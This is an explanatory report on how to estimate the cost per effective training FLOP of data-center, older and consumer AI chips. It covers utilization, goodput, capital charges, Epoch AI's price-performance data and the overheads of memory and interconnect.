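# Cost per effective training FLOP across leading-edge, older and consumer AI hardware

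## How to cost a unit of useful training computation

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, on chips built for that work. This arithmetic is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it can do per second, written FLOP/s, and a trillion per second is one TFLOP/s. Buyers already want more of the fastest chips than they can get. If a law or a manufacturing bottleneck capped the supply and the price rose, at what price would buyers turn to older chips, or to the graphics cards sold for personal computers?

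Dividing a chip's advertised speed by its price works well enough for measuring a trend across several years, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two chips. Epoch AI's overview *What you need to know about AI chips* uses this method for Nvidia's flagships and reports that the H100 of 2022 cost $34,000, six times as much as the P100 of 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The advertised speed is a peak, and training runs stay well below it. This shortfall would cancel out of the comparison if it were proportionally the same for every chip, but chips with slow links or little memory tend to fall further short. The chip's price is also only part of the all-in cost, which includes its share of the server, network, building, power, repair and financing.

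A cost comparison between chips has to use effective training FLOP, the operations that count toward the finished model. The break-even premium is the percentage rise in a leading-edge chip's price at which a substitute gives as many effective training FLOP per dollar.

### Three classes of hardware

A leading-edge chip is a current or recent top data-center accelerator, such as Nvidia's GB300. An older or cut-down chip is either an earlier-generation data-center accelerator, such as the A100 of 2020, or one sold with reduced speed or links, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. A consumer card, such as the RTX 4090, is a graphics card for a personal computer. It can do the same arithmetic, but Nvidia did not design it to work in groups of thousands.

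One way to separate leading-edge from older hardware is by how long a chip is used to train frontier models. Epoch AI measured this for five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, counting from each chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when published. The median time was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Publication comes weeks or months after training ends, so the actual period of use is slightly shorter. By this measure, the H100, now four years old, is on the border between leading-edge and older hardware. Epoch excluded consumer cards as less relevant to large training runs.

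The 3.9-year figure comes from a market in which better chips kept arriving. Under a cap, laboratories would have less reason to retire working chips, so the figure would probably rise.

### Number formats and rated speed

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise but need less memory and circuitry. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed.

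NVIDIA's datasheet BF16 speeds for the H100 and GB300 are twice the peak for ordinary training. They assume sparsity, in which the model has zeros in a fixed pattern that let the chip skip half the multiplications, whereas ordinary training is dense and does all of them. The H100's listed 1,979 TFLOP/s therefore becomes 989 dense TFLOP/s. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists 360,000 TFLOP/s for a rack of 72 chips, which becomes 2,500 dense TFLOP/s per chip.

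| Format | H100, dense TFLOP/s | GB300, dense TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 83 |
| BF16 | 989 | 2,500 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | not supported | 15,000 |

(The leap from FP32 to BF16 is much more than a doubling because the chips' fast matrix circuits do not work in full FP32.)

Whether a buyer can use the lower rows of the table depends on the training method. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes FP8 training as already widespread, and tests a 4-bit format by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). The model scored 62.58% on a standard knowledge test, against 62.62% for a matching model trained in FP8. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) extended the method to runs of up to 25 trillion tokens. Training diverged when the researchers put every linear layer into FP4, so they kept about 16% of those layers in BF16,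 and the attention calculations and embeddings in BF16 or FP32. A GB300 therefore does not train six times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, despite that ratio in the table. Lower-precision formats still favor new hardware, because an A100 has no FP8 circuits and its owner is limited to the slower rows.

### What a training step does

Training repeats a short cycle, and Llama 3's schedule set 1.2 million repetitions. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs, divides the cycle into three parts. A forward pass runs a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. A backward pass computes the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the error. An optimization step then adjusts the parameters.

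A frontier training run would take centuries on one chip, so developers split each batch across many. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the text. The forward pass needs no communication between chips, but *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* explains that the chips must combine their gradients at the end of every step so that all the copies change in the same way. No chip can safely start the next step until that exchange finishes.

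Large models do not fit on one chip, so training them requires much more data to move between chips. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the memory for the parameters and optimizer state of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model at up to 10.8 terabytes. Storing that much would take 135 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips, which must swap partial results many times per step. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers and passes the intermediate results from one chip to the next. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on 16,384 H100s that combined both methods. Eight chips in a server shared each layer, sixteen such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 pipelines ran side by side on different text. The heaviest exchanges stayed inside the server, where the links are fastest. Consumer cards lack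 such links, which accounts for a good part of their disadvantage.

### MFU and goodput

Converting peak speed to effective speed requires two numbers. The first is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the FLOP/s a job theoretically needs to run at its observed speed, divided by the chips' peak FLOP/s.

> MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

For most language models, the FLOP per token come to about six times the number of parameters in use, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. This count includes only operations the model requires. If a chip discards an intermediate result to save memory and recomputes it later, the recomputation is not counted. MFU is therefore a stricter measure than the "GPU utilization" on an engineer's dashboard, which can stay high while the chip waits on its memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for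 Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

Meta's 16,384 H100s each did about 400 TFLOP/s of model arithmetic, an MFU of 41%. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, a figure cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% in steady running on 6,144 GB300s. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses just 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token, so its low MFU doesn't show that the GB300 is inefficient.

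The peak in the cost formula has to be the same peak used to calculate the MFU. Reflection calculated its 21% MFU using 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak of a lower-power variant of the chip. With the 2,500 TFLOP/s in the table above, the MFU would be 19%. Using the peak for a different number format can cause a much larger error. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports the speed of FP4 training as a percentage of the BF16 peak, which is a sensible way to compare throughput, but multiplying that percentage by the FP4 peak would overstate the useful work sixfold on a GB300.

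The second number, goodput, is the share of paid hours that produces lasting training progress. Time is lost when a chip fails, when the job restarts, and when it repeats steps done since its last checkpoint. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure may stop them all. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still kept effective training time above 90%. Goodput in Reflection's pretraining run was 77.0% overall and 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, after a batch of fixes.

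Failures interrupt training more often on slower chips, because it takes more of them to provide the same computing power. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) states that a cluster's average time between failures equals that of one chip divided by the number of chips. The A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), so matching the peak of one H100 takes a little over three A100s. If each chip is equally reliable, an A100 cluster fails about three times as often as an H100 cluster with the same peak.

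Whether a loss counts against MFU or goodput is a bookkeeping choice, so it is easy to count one twice or not at all. After each restart, Reflection's job took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal MFU. The company counted that time in MFU, which averaged 18% over the whole run, but not in goodput, so multiplying the steady 21% MFU by goodput would miss the loss. The 77.0% goodput figure also counts as lost 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work. Excluding those days, it would be about 83%. However, Reflection trained on only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest as spares for low-priority jobs. A buyer with no such jobs would pay for eight idle chips in every rack.

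Reflection's figures also allow a check on the whole method. Multiplying chips × peak × average MFU × goodput × time gives 3.6 × 10^24 effective FLOP. Counting six operations per active parameter per token, over 23.8 trillion training tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24. The two estimates agree to within 10%, about as closely as the rounded inputs allow.

### The cost formula

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so for a chip that the user owns:

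> cost per effective FLOP = (hourly capital charge + hourly power and hosting) ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput)

For a rented chip the rent replaces everything above the line, since the provider has already paid for the hardware, electricity and building.

The capital charge turns a purchase price into an hourly one. It depends on how long the chip stays in use, the interest on the money tied up in it, and what it fetches at the end. With purchase price P, resale value S, annual interest rate r and a life of n years of 8,760 hours:

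> hourly capital charge = [P − S ÷ (1 + r)^n] × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n] ÷ 8,760

The first bracket is the purchase price minus the present value of the resale price. The rest of the formula converts this amount into an hourly cost, using the formula for equal loan repayments.

Patel and Nishball put the servers of a 100,000-chip H100 cluster at more than $4 billion, or more than $40,000 a chip. This illustration assumes $50,000 a chip including the network. With a four-year life, 10% interest and a resale value of $10,000, the charge is $1.55 an hour. Without interest, spreading the $40,000 of lost value over four years would give $1.14. If the chip were worthless at the end of the four years, the charge would be $1.80. If it lasted only two years and still sold for $10,000, the charge would be $2.75.

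The assumed lifetime of a chip therefore has a large effect on its estimated cost, and investors disagree about it. The short-seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies inflate their profits by assuming their AI chips will last too long. But *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, found that H100 rents rose 22% in a month, four years after the chip's launch, as companies that could not get newer chips rented it instead. A cap on new supply would presumably also increase demand for older chips, so longer lifetimes look like the safer assumption here.

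Power costs little by comparison. Electricity for Patel and Nishball's cluster would cost $123.9 million a year at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 14 cents per chip-hour. With another 30 cents an hour for the building, staff and repairs (again an illustrative figure), the owned H100 costs about $2.00 an hour.

### An H100 at $3.00 an hour

The next example uses the same chip, rented for $3.00 an hour and training in BF16 at 40% MFU and 90% goodput. These inputs are also illustrative, though none is far from observed values. Meta's run had an MFU of 38 to 43%. The rent falls between two October 2026 figures in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which gives $2.74 on an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.95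 by late November.

At its peak speed, the chip could do 3,600 × 989 × 10^12, or 3.56 × 10^18, FLOP in an hour. Multiplying by 0.40 and 0.90 leaves 1.28 × 10^18 effective FLOP. At $3 an hour, that is about $2.34 per 10^18 effective FLOP, compared with 84 cents at the datasheet speed. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at this rate.

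| Change to the example | Cost per 10^18 effective FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | $2.34 |
| MFU falls to 20% | $4.68 |
| Rent doubles to $6.00 | $4.68 |
| Both | $9.36 |
| Goodput falls to 80% | $2.63 |
| FP8 at 35% MFU | $1.34 |
| Owned, at $2.00 an hour | $1.56 |

Halving MFU raises the cost per effective FLOP as much as doubling the rent does, so a substitute that trains at half the H100's MFU has to cost half as much per peak FLOP to match it. The FP8 row uses the best MFU that Patel and Nishball report for that format on H100s. FP8 has a lower MFU than BF16 but twice the peak throughput, so its cost per effective FLOP is more than 40% lower, and a buyer who compared the two formats by MFU alone would pick the more expensive one.

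## Datasets of chip prices and rated speeds

The cost formula uses a price and a peak speed for every chip. Most public figures for both come from one research group, Epoch AI. The prices are estimates, often with wide ranges. The speeds come from datasheets, but the choice of number format can move a chip from the bottom of a ranking to near the top.

### From graphics cards to AI accelerators

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older lists of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip in both consumer cards and Nvidia's data-center accelerators). Removing duplicates and anything from before 2006 left 470 models from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, the newest from 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the whole set, every 2.07 years among the 26 models commonly used for machine learning, and every 2.95 years among the models that led the field each month. The machine-learning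 figure did not differ significantly from the overall one, and the researchers suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better cards.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on 47 accelerators used in notable machine-learning experiments. It estimated that FP32 computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9. For chips with a release price, the researchers adjusted that price for inflation and spread it over two years of use. For chips available only for rent, such as Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), they started from Google Cloud's rental price and assumed that 40% was profit.

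Both studies relied on FP32 because more GPUs had a published speed in that format than in any other. This had little effect on the trend. Among 91 GPUs in the 2022 study that also had a 16-bit speed, the doubling time was 2.30 years. The format matters much more for choosing which chip to buy, and the 2023 study warned that FP32 comparisons are biased against specialized machine-learning chips.

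The current version of this work is Epoch AI's Machine Learning Hardware database, which covers more than 180 accelerators and was last updated in November 2026. A chip qualifies if someone trained a notable model on it, if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for that purpose. Epoch AI takes speeds from datasheets and release prices from news reports and price archives, but many cells are empty. Because the database lists only release prices, it can show what an A100 cost in 2020 but not what one costs now.

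### Performance per dollar since 2023

A newer analysis by Epoch AI is closer to what a buyer needs. It covers 24 data-center chips but no consumer cards, and combines each chip's estimated purchase price with its estimated sales in every quarter from 2023 through 2025.

The analysis measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. US export controls use the same measure. For most chips, TPP doesn't depend on the choice of format, because halving the bits doubles the speed. For example, the H100 does 989 trillion dense operations per second in 16-bit BF16 and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit FP8. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, in trillions of bit-operations per second.

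For each quarter, the researchers divide the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money that buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars:

> performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

By this measure, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years. It rose by 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The growth came mostly from buyers switching chips, since the analysis gives every chip except the H100 a single price for the whole period.

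The scores for individual chips are more useful for comparing costs. Each score is the chip's performance per dollar divided by the H100's at its 2025 price. The prices below are from Epoch AI's account of how it made its estimates.

| Chip | Estimated price | TPP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 2,400 | 0.32 |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 5,000 | 0.65 |
| H100 | $26,000 | 15,800 | 1.00 |
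| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 40,000 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 60,000 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 10,700 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 14,700 | 5.88 |

(The A100's score is from late 2023 and the H20's from the third quarter of 2025, the last quarters in which the analysis has sales for them.)

At these prices the A100 and H20 are poor value. An A100 costs a little under half as much as an H100 but has less than a third of its speed. The H20 costs about the same as the A100 and has 15% of the H100's speed.

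### The GB300's lead over the GB200

The GB300 is an exception to the rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, because it is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. NVIDIA rates both the GB200 and the GB300 at 5,000 dense TFLOP/s in FP8, but in FP4 it rates the GB200 at 10,000 and the GB300 at 15,000. In Epoch AI's table of hardware speeds, both chips reach 2,500 in BF16. Both therefore have a TPP of 40,000 in BF16 and FP8, but the GB300 reaches 60,000 in FP4.

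The score of 2.33 must come from the FP4 rating. With a TPP of 60,000, that score implies a price of about $42,000, within the estimated range. A TPP of 40,000 would imply $28,000, well below the price of the slower GB200. For training in BF16 or FP8, the GB300's score has to be reduced by a third, to 1.55. This is lower than the GB200's 1.76 because the GB300 costs more and has the same peak speed in those formats.

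Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, but the figure would be about 25 without the FP4 bonus. The 49% annual growth rate also depends on the bonus, because GB300s made up just over half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Refitting the trend to the published quarterly figures, with the GB300's scores cut by a third, gives growth of about 40% a year.

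Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) warns that TPP can mislead when the chips are from different generations, and compares training costs in FP8 instead. It estimates that an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, has 70% of the FP8 speed per dollar of a B300, the GB300's close relative. The corrected scores similarly put the H100 at 64% of the GB300, while the uncorrected scores put it at 43%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the sales estimates, also avoids the problem by converting every chip into H100 equivalents based on its dense 8-bit speed, so a GB200 and a GB300 count the same.

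A buyer who can train in FP4 gets some of the format's advantage. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of no frontier company whose training gained from Blackwell's extra FP4 speed, but Nvidia's long Nemotron 3 runs have since used the format. Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports a result from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which 512 GB300s pretrained a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to a set quality in 64.6 minutes using FP4. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200s using FP8, less than the three times that peak ratings would suggest. Both the chip and the format differed, and the GB200 can also run FP4, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain needed the newer chip.

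TPP leaves out other improvements in the GB300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory against the GB200's 192 and does one slow step of the attention calculation about twice as fast. Either improvement could raise its MFU, even in BF16. But 1.55 is the right figure for peak speed per dollar in BF16 and FP8 training.

### How FP32 changes the ranking

The choice of format causes a much larger error in Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses Epoch's speeds and prices. The chart divides each GPU's peak FP32 speed by its launch price in 2024 dollars. Using FP32 throughout allows a comparison between GPUs fifteen years apart, and the chart's notes mention that modern training usually runs in faster formats. *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* (Ponce, 2026) redraws the series, which has 51 GPUs from 2008 to 2023. AMD's RX 7900 XTX,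 a gaming card, ranks highest, with more than 50 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

An FP32 rating leaves out tensor cores, the fast matrix circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training. Data-center chips are far ahead in this respect. Tensor cores make the H100 about fifteen times as fast in BF16 as in FP32, but they make the RTX 4090 only twice as fast.

The RTX 4090 costs about a sixteenth as much as the H100, with a list price of $1,599 according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026). In FP32 it is rated at 83 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 67, so it offers 20 times as much speed per dollar. In dense BF16 it is rated at 165 TFLOP/s and the H100 at 989, which reduces its advantage per dollar to 2.7 times.

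Even within BF16 and FP16, the RTX 4090 has more than one rated speed. Multiplying two tables of numbers involves adding up long lists of products. If the running total has only 16 bits, rounding can lose the small contributions, so training software normally keeps the total in FP32, which is called FP32 accumulation. This doesn't slow the H100, but it halves the RTX 4090's peak speed. The specification page *RTX 4090*, from the GPU rental marketplace Vast.ai, lists 330 TFLOP/s for FP16 with a 16-bit total and 165 with a 32-bit total. Epoch AI's hardware table lists 330 as the card's 16-bit tensor speed. Using that entry would put the card's advantage over the H100 in speed per dollar at 5.4 times, double the correct figure.

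The next table compares the chips on all three measures, with the H100 set to 1. The FP32 column uses the same prices as the scores, with a middle value where there is a range.

| Chip | TPP per dollar | Dense BF16 per dollar | FP32 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.9 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 1.55 | 0.7 |
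| RTX 4090 | not scored | 2.7 | 20 |

The H20 is the worst data-center chip in the table for training, but it ranks first among them on FP32 speed per dollar, with twice the GB300's figure. Nvidia cut the H20's tensor speed to get under the export limit but left it with about two-thirds of the H100's FP32 speed, which is of little use for training a language model.

FP32 can also misrank consumer cards against each other. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 speed per dollar, while the RTX 4090 was about ten times better in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. Training seldom uses INT4, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure the difference in training costs, but it shows how poorly an FP32 ranking reflects tensor-core speed.

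The RTX 4090's remaining advantage of 2.7 times is substantial, but on chip cost alone it would disappear if the card trained at 37% of the H100's MFU. Its 24 gigabytes of memory and slow links make a low MFU likely on large models.

### What the prices cover

Epoch AI's prices are for the bare chip or module, without the server, network or building. Epoch AI cites one breakdown in which an eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its chips, and found public listings for H100 servers at around $35,000 per chip. Nvidia's A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or $25,000 per chip, about twice the bare-chip price used in the scores. Using server prices of $35,000 per chip for the H100 and $25,000 for the A100 would lower the A100's score from 0.65 to 0.44.

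*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI analysis, instead divides the release price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the server and the links between its chips. These prices are more complete, but they show what older chips cost when new. The A100's $25,000 is a fair record of its price in 2020 but a poor guide to its price six years later. For a buyer choosing a substitute today, the current rent or resale price matters more than either figure.

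The scores use one price per chip at any given time, although customers pay very different amounts. The H100's price of $26,000 is a compromise between several kinds of evidence. Nvidia's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. A year earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated the H100's price at $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. Small differences between scores mean little because prices are so uncertain. If the H100's price were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and the A100's at the top of its own, the A100's score would be 0.46. With the prices at the opposite ends, it would be 0.95, nearly equal to the H100's.

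The GB300's price is uncertain in a different way, because Epoch AI partly extrapolated it from the GB200's. It added 10% to 20%, based on analysts' estimates for whole racks and the cost of the extra memory. The two chips have the same BF16 speed, so the finding that the GB300 is worse value in BF16 holds if it costs any more than the GB200.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

The TPU v6e and Trainium2 have by far the highest scores, mainly because their prices exclude the chip designer's profit. Nvidia sells its chips to outside customers, so its prices include its profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, and Epoch AI's analysis prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. An outside customer renting a TPU also pays Google's margin.

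Epoch AI estimates the TPU's price by adding the costs of the processor die, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board and testing. For the v6e, these total between $1,600 and $1,900. It then adds the profit of Broadcom, which handles the chip's physical design and orders its manufacture. With a gross margin of about 60%, the median estimate of what Google pays is $4,100. The Trainium2 figure is less well supported because it relies on a single SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000.

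Nvidia's chips would also look cheap if priced at production cost. By a similar calculation, a B200 (the version of the GB200's processor for ordinary servers) costs about $6,400 to produce and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. With both chips priced at production cost, the TPU v6e provides about 1.5 times as much dense BF16 speed per dollar as the B200. In the published scores, it provides more than three times as much as the GB200. Most of the TPU's advantage in those scores therefore comes from the difference in profit margins.

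Google and Amazon get their chips at these prices, so the scores are meaningful for them. For anyone else, the scores are an upper limit on the chips' value for money. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to adjust its price data to include what those customers pay, which should lower the TPU's scores.

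## Calculations of what memory, networking and power cost

At the prices given earlier, an A100 costs roughly eight times as much as an RTX 4090 but is less than twice as fast in dense BF16. One explanation offered in 2023 for such gaps was that buyers of data-center chips pay mainly for memory and communication. The specifications fit this explanation, since the A100 has 3.3 times the 4090's memory and its links to other chips in the server run at 600 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the 4090.

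Later estimates of production costs partly support the explanation. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory at $2,900, the packaging at $1,100, the waste from failed packages at about $1,000, and the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, at $900. Across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%.

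Production accounts for only about a fifth of the B200's price. SemiAnalysis estimated that almost $190,000 of the $270,000 price of an eight-chip H100 server was Nvidia's gross profit, before research and other overheads. Nvidia can charge this much because memory and fast links make a chip more useful in large training jobs.

Nvidia also holds back its consumer cards. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s and reports that Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between cards, even though the hardware supports them. It also describes as artificial the limit that halves the card's speed when it accumulates in FP32. Part of the consumer card's disadvantage is therefore a commercial decision, which Nvidia could reverse or reinforce.

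### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter for standard mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a more precise FP32 copy of the parameters for the updates. The 16-bit parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, and the FP32 copy takes four. The remaining eight hold two running averages, of the gradient and of its square, which the common optimizer Adam uses to set the size of each update.

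A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes before it has processed any text.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to hold 1,120 GB |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 35 |
| H100 | 80 | 14 |
| B200 | 192 | 6 |

Consumer cards have plenty of memory for their price and speed. At list price, 47 RTX 4090s cost about $75,000, while 14 H100s with about the same total memory cost about $364,000. Per TFLOP/s of dense BF16, an RTX 5090 has almost twice as much memory as an H100. But each consumer card has less memory than an H100, so a model has to be spread over more chips, which then have more data to exchange.

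Developers can use fewer than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. Patel and Nishball's figure of 10.8 terabytes for the weights and optimizer state of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model works out to 6 bytes per parameter. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), a training program for consumer cards, stores the main copy and both running averages in 16 bits each, which takes 6 bytes per parameter instead of the standard 12. Developers have three other ways to fit a model into small memories, and each takes some extra time.

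**Sharding** divides the stored values among the chips instead of keeping a full copy on each. Rajbhandari and colleagues divide the optimizer state first, then the gradients, then the parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model on many chips, sharding the optimizer state leaves at least 280 gigabytes on each chip, and sharding the gradients as well leaves 140. Only full sharding fits the model on an H100 or a consumer card. Sharding the optimizer state and gradients adds no communication in their basic scheme, but full sharding adds 50%, because every chip must fetch each layer's parameters before using them. On slow links, communication can take up most of the run. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with ROUNDPIPE* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a fully sharded job on a consumer server spent about 70% of its time communicating.

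**Recomputation** reduces the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. A single 16,000-token text produces 68 gigabytes of activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If the chip keeps only the input to each layer, this falls to about 4 gigabytes, but the chip must repeat the forward pass. The forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token and the backward pass takes four, so the repeat raises the total by a third, from six to eight. A job that would otherwise run at 40% MFU therefore drops to 30%. Developers often use recomputation on data-center chips too, so only part of this slowdown is specific to consumer cards.

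**Offloading** moves data to the server's ordinary memory, which is plentiful but which the card can reach only over the PCIe link. It suits parameters better than activations. Luo, Gao and colleagues found that an RTX 4090 could recompute a layer's activations 2.4 to 5.8 times as fast as it could reload them. A card can load a layer's parameters once and use them on many tokens. An RTX 4090 at its peak speed does 165 trillion operations per second and can receive 32 billion bytes per second. Each parameter takes two bytes to load and needs two operations per token, so loading takes no longer than the forward pass once the card processes about 5,200 tokens per load. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so the card must process many more tokens per load for the computation to take as long as the transfer.

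The server's processor can also run the optimizer. For a 32-billion-parameter model this takes 9.6 seconds per step, which is long enough to delay training. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) hides the delay by letting the GPU begin its next step before the update is ready, using parameters that are one step old. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that this doesn't harm training. Their system needs about 20 bytes of server memory per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model.

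With these methods, a single card can train a fairly large model. *MegaTrain* (2026) reports training models of up to 14 billion parameters on one 48-gigabyte workstation card, in a machine with 251 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A shortage of card memory therefore seldom makes a job impossible, but it does mean that more data has to move over the links.

### Exchanging gradients

A common way to combine gradients in data parallelism is the ring all-reduce, and *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes how Nvidia's communication library carries it out. Each of N chips cuts its gradients into N segments. It sends one segment to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds the complete sum for one segment. Another N − 1 rounds carry the completed segments to every chip. As *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026)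 sets out, each chip sends and receives:

> data per chip = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of the gradients is the number of parameters times the bytes per value. In BF16, a 2-billion-parameter model has 4 gigabytes of gradients and a 70-billion-parameter model has 140 gigabytes. With eight chips, each chip sends 7 gigabytes for the smaller model and 245 gigabytes for the larger.

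The next table compares the exchange with the arithmetic, assuming that each chip processes 65,536 tokens per step at 40% of its dense BF16 peak. The link speeds for the RTX 5090 are measurements by Luo, Cui and colleagues, with Nvidia's standard driver and with a modified one that allows direct transfers. The NVLink speed is the rated maximum in one direction, which flatters the H100 somewhat. (No chip here could hold the whole 70-billion-parameter model, so those rows only illustrate the times.)

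| | RTX 5090, standard driver | RTX 5090, modified driver | H100, NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link speed | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| 2 billion parameters: exchange | 0.47 s | 0.26 s | 0.016 s |
| 2 billion parameters: arithmetic | 9.4 s | 9.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 70 billion parameters: exchange | 17 s | 9.0 s | 0.54 s |
| 70 billion parameters: arithmetic | 328 s | 328 s | 70 s |
| Exchange as a share of arithmetic | 5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

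The H100's link is 16 times as fast as the RTX 5090's with the modified driver, but its advantage in the last row is only 3.5 times, because the slower card also takes longer over its arithmetic. The share is the same for both models because a larger model needs proportionally more of both. For a large number of chips:

> exchange time ÷ arithmetic time ≈ (2 × achieved FLOP/s per chip) ÷ (3 × tokens per chip × link speed in bytes per second)

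The number of tokens per chip matters most here, and it falls as a developer adds chips to a batch of fixed size. The Puro-2B run, for example, began on 24 cards, with a batch of 6.3 million tokens and about 12.9 seconds per step. At the 19.93 gigabytes per second that the researchers measured across three servers, an all-reduce of the whole model would take 0.38 seconds, or 3% of the step. On 96 cards, each step took about 4.1 seconds, so the same all-reduce would take about 10% of the step if the link speed stayed the same. The speed per card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s, which the researchers attribute partly to gradient synchronization.

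Chips can do some of the exchange during computation by sending the gradients for the last layers while they are still computing those for the earlier ones. FP8 reduces the time available for this overlap because it shortens the arithmetic but leaves BF16 gradients the same size.

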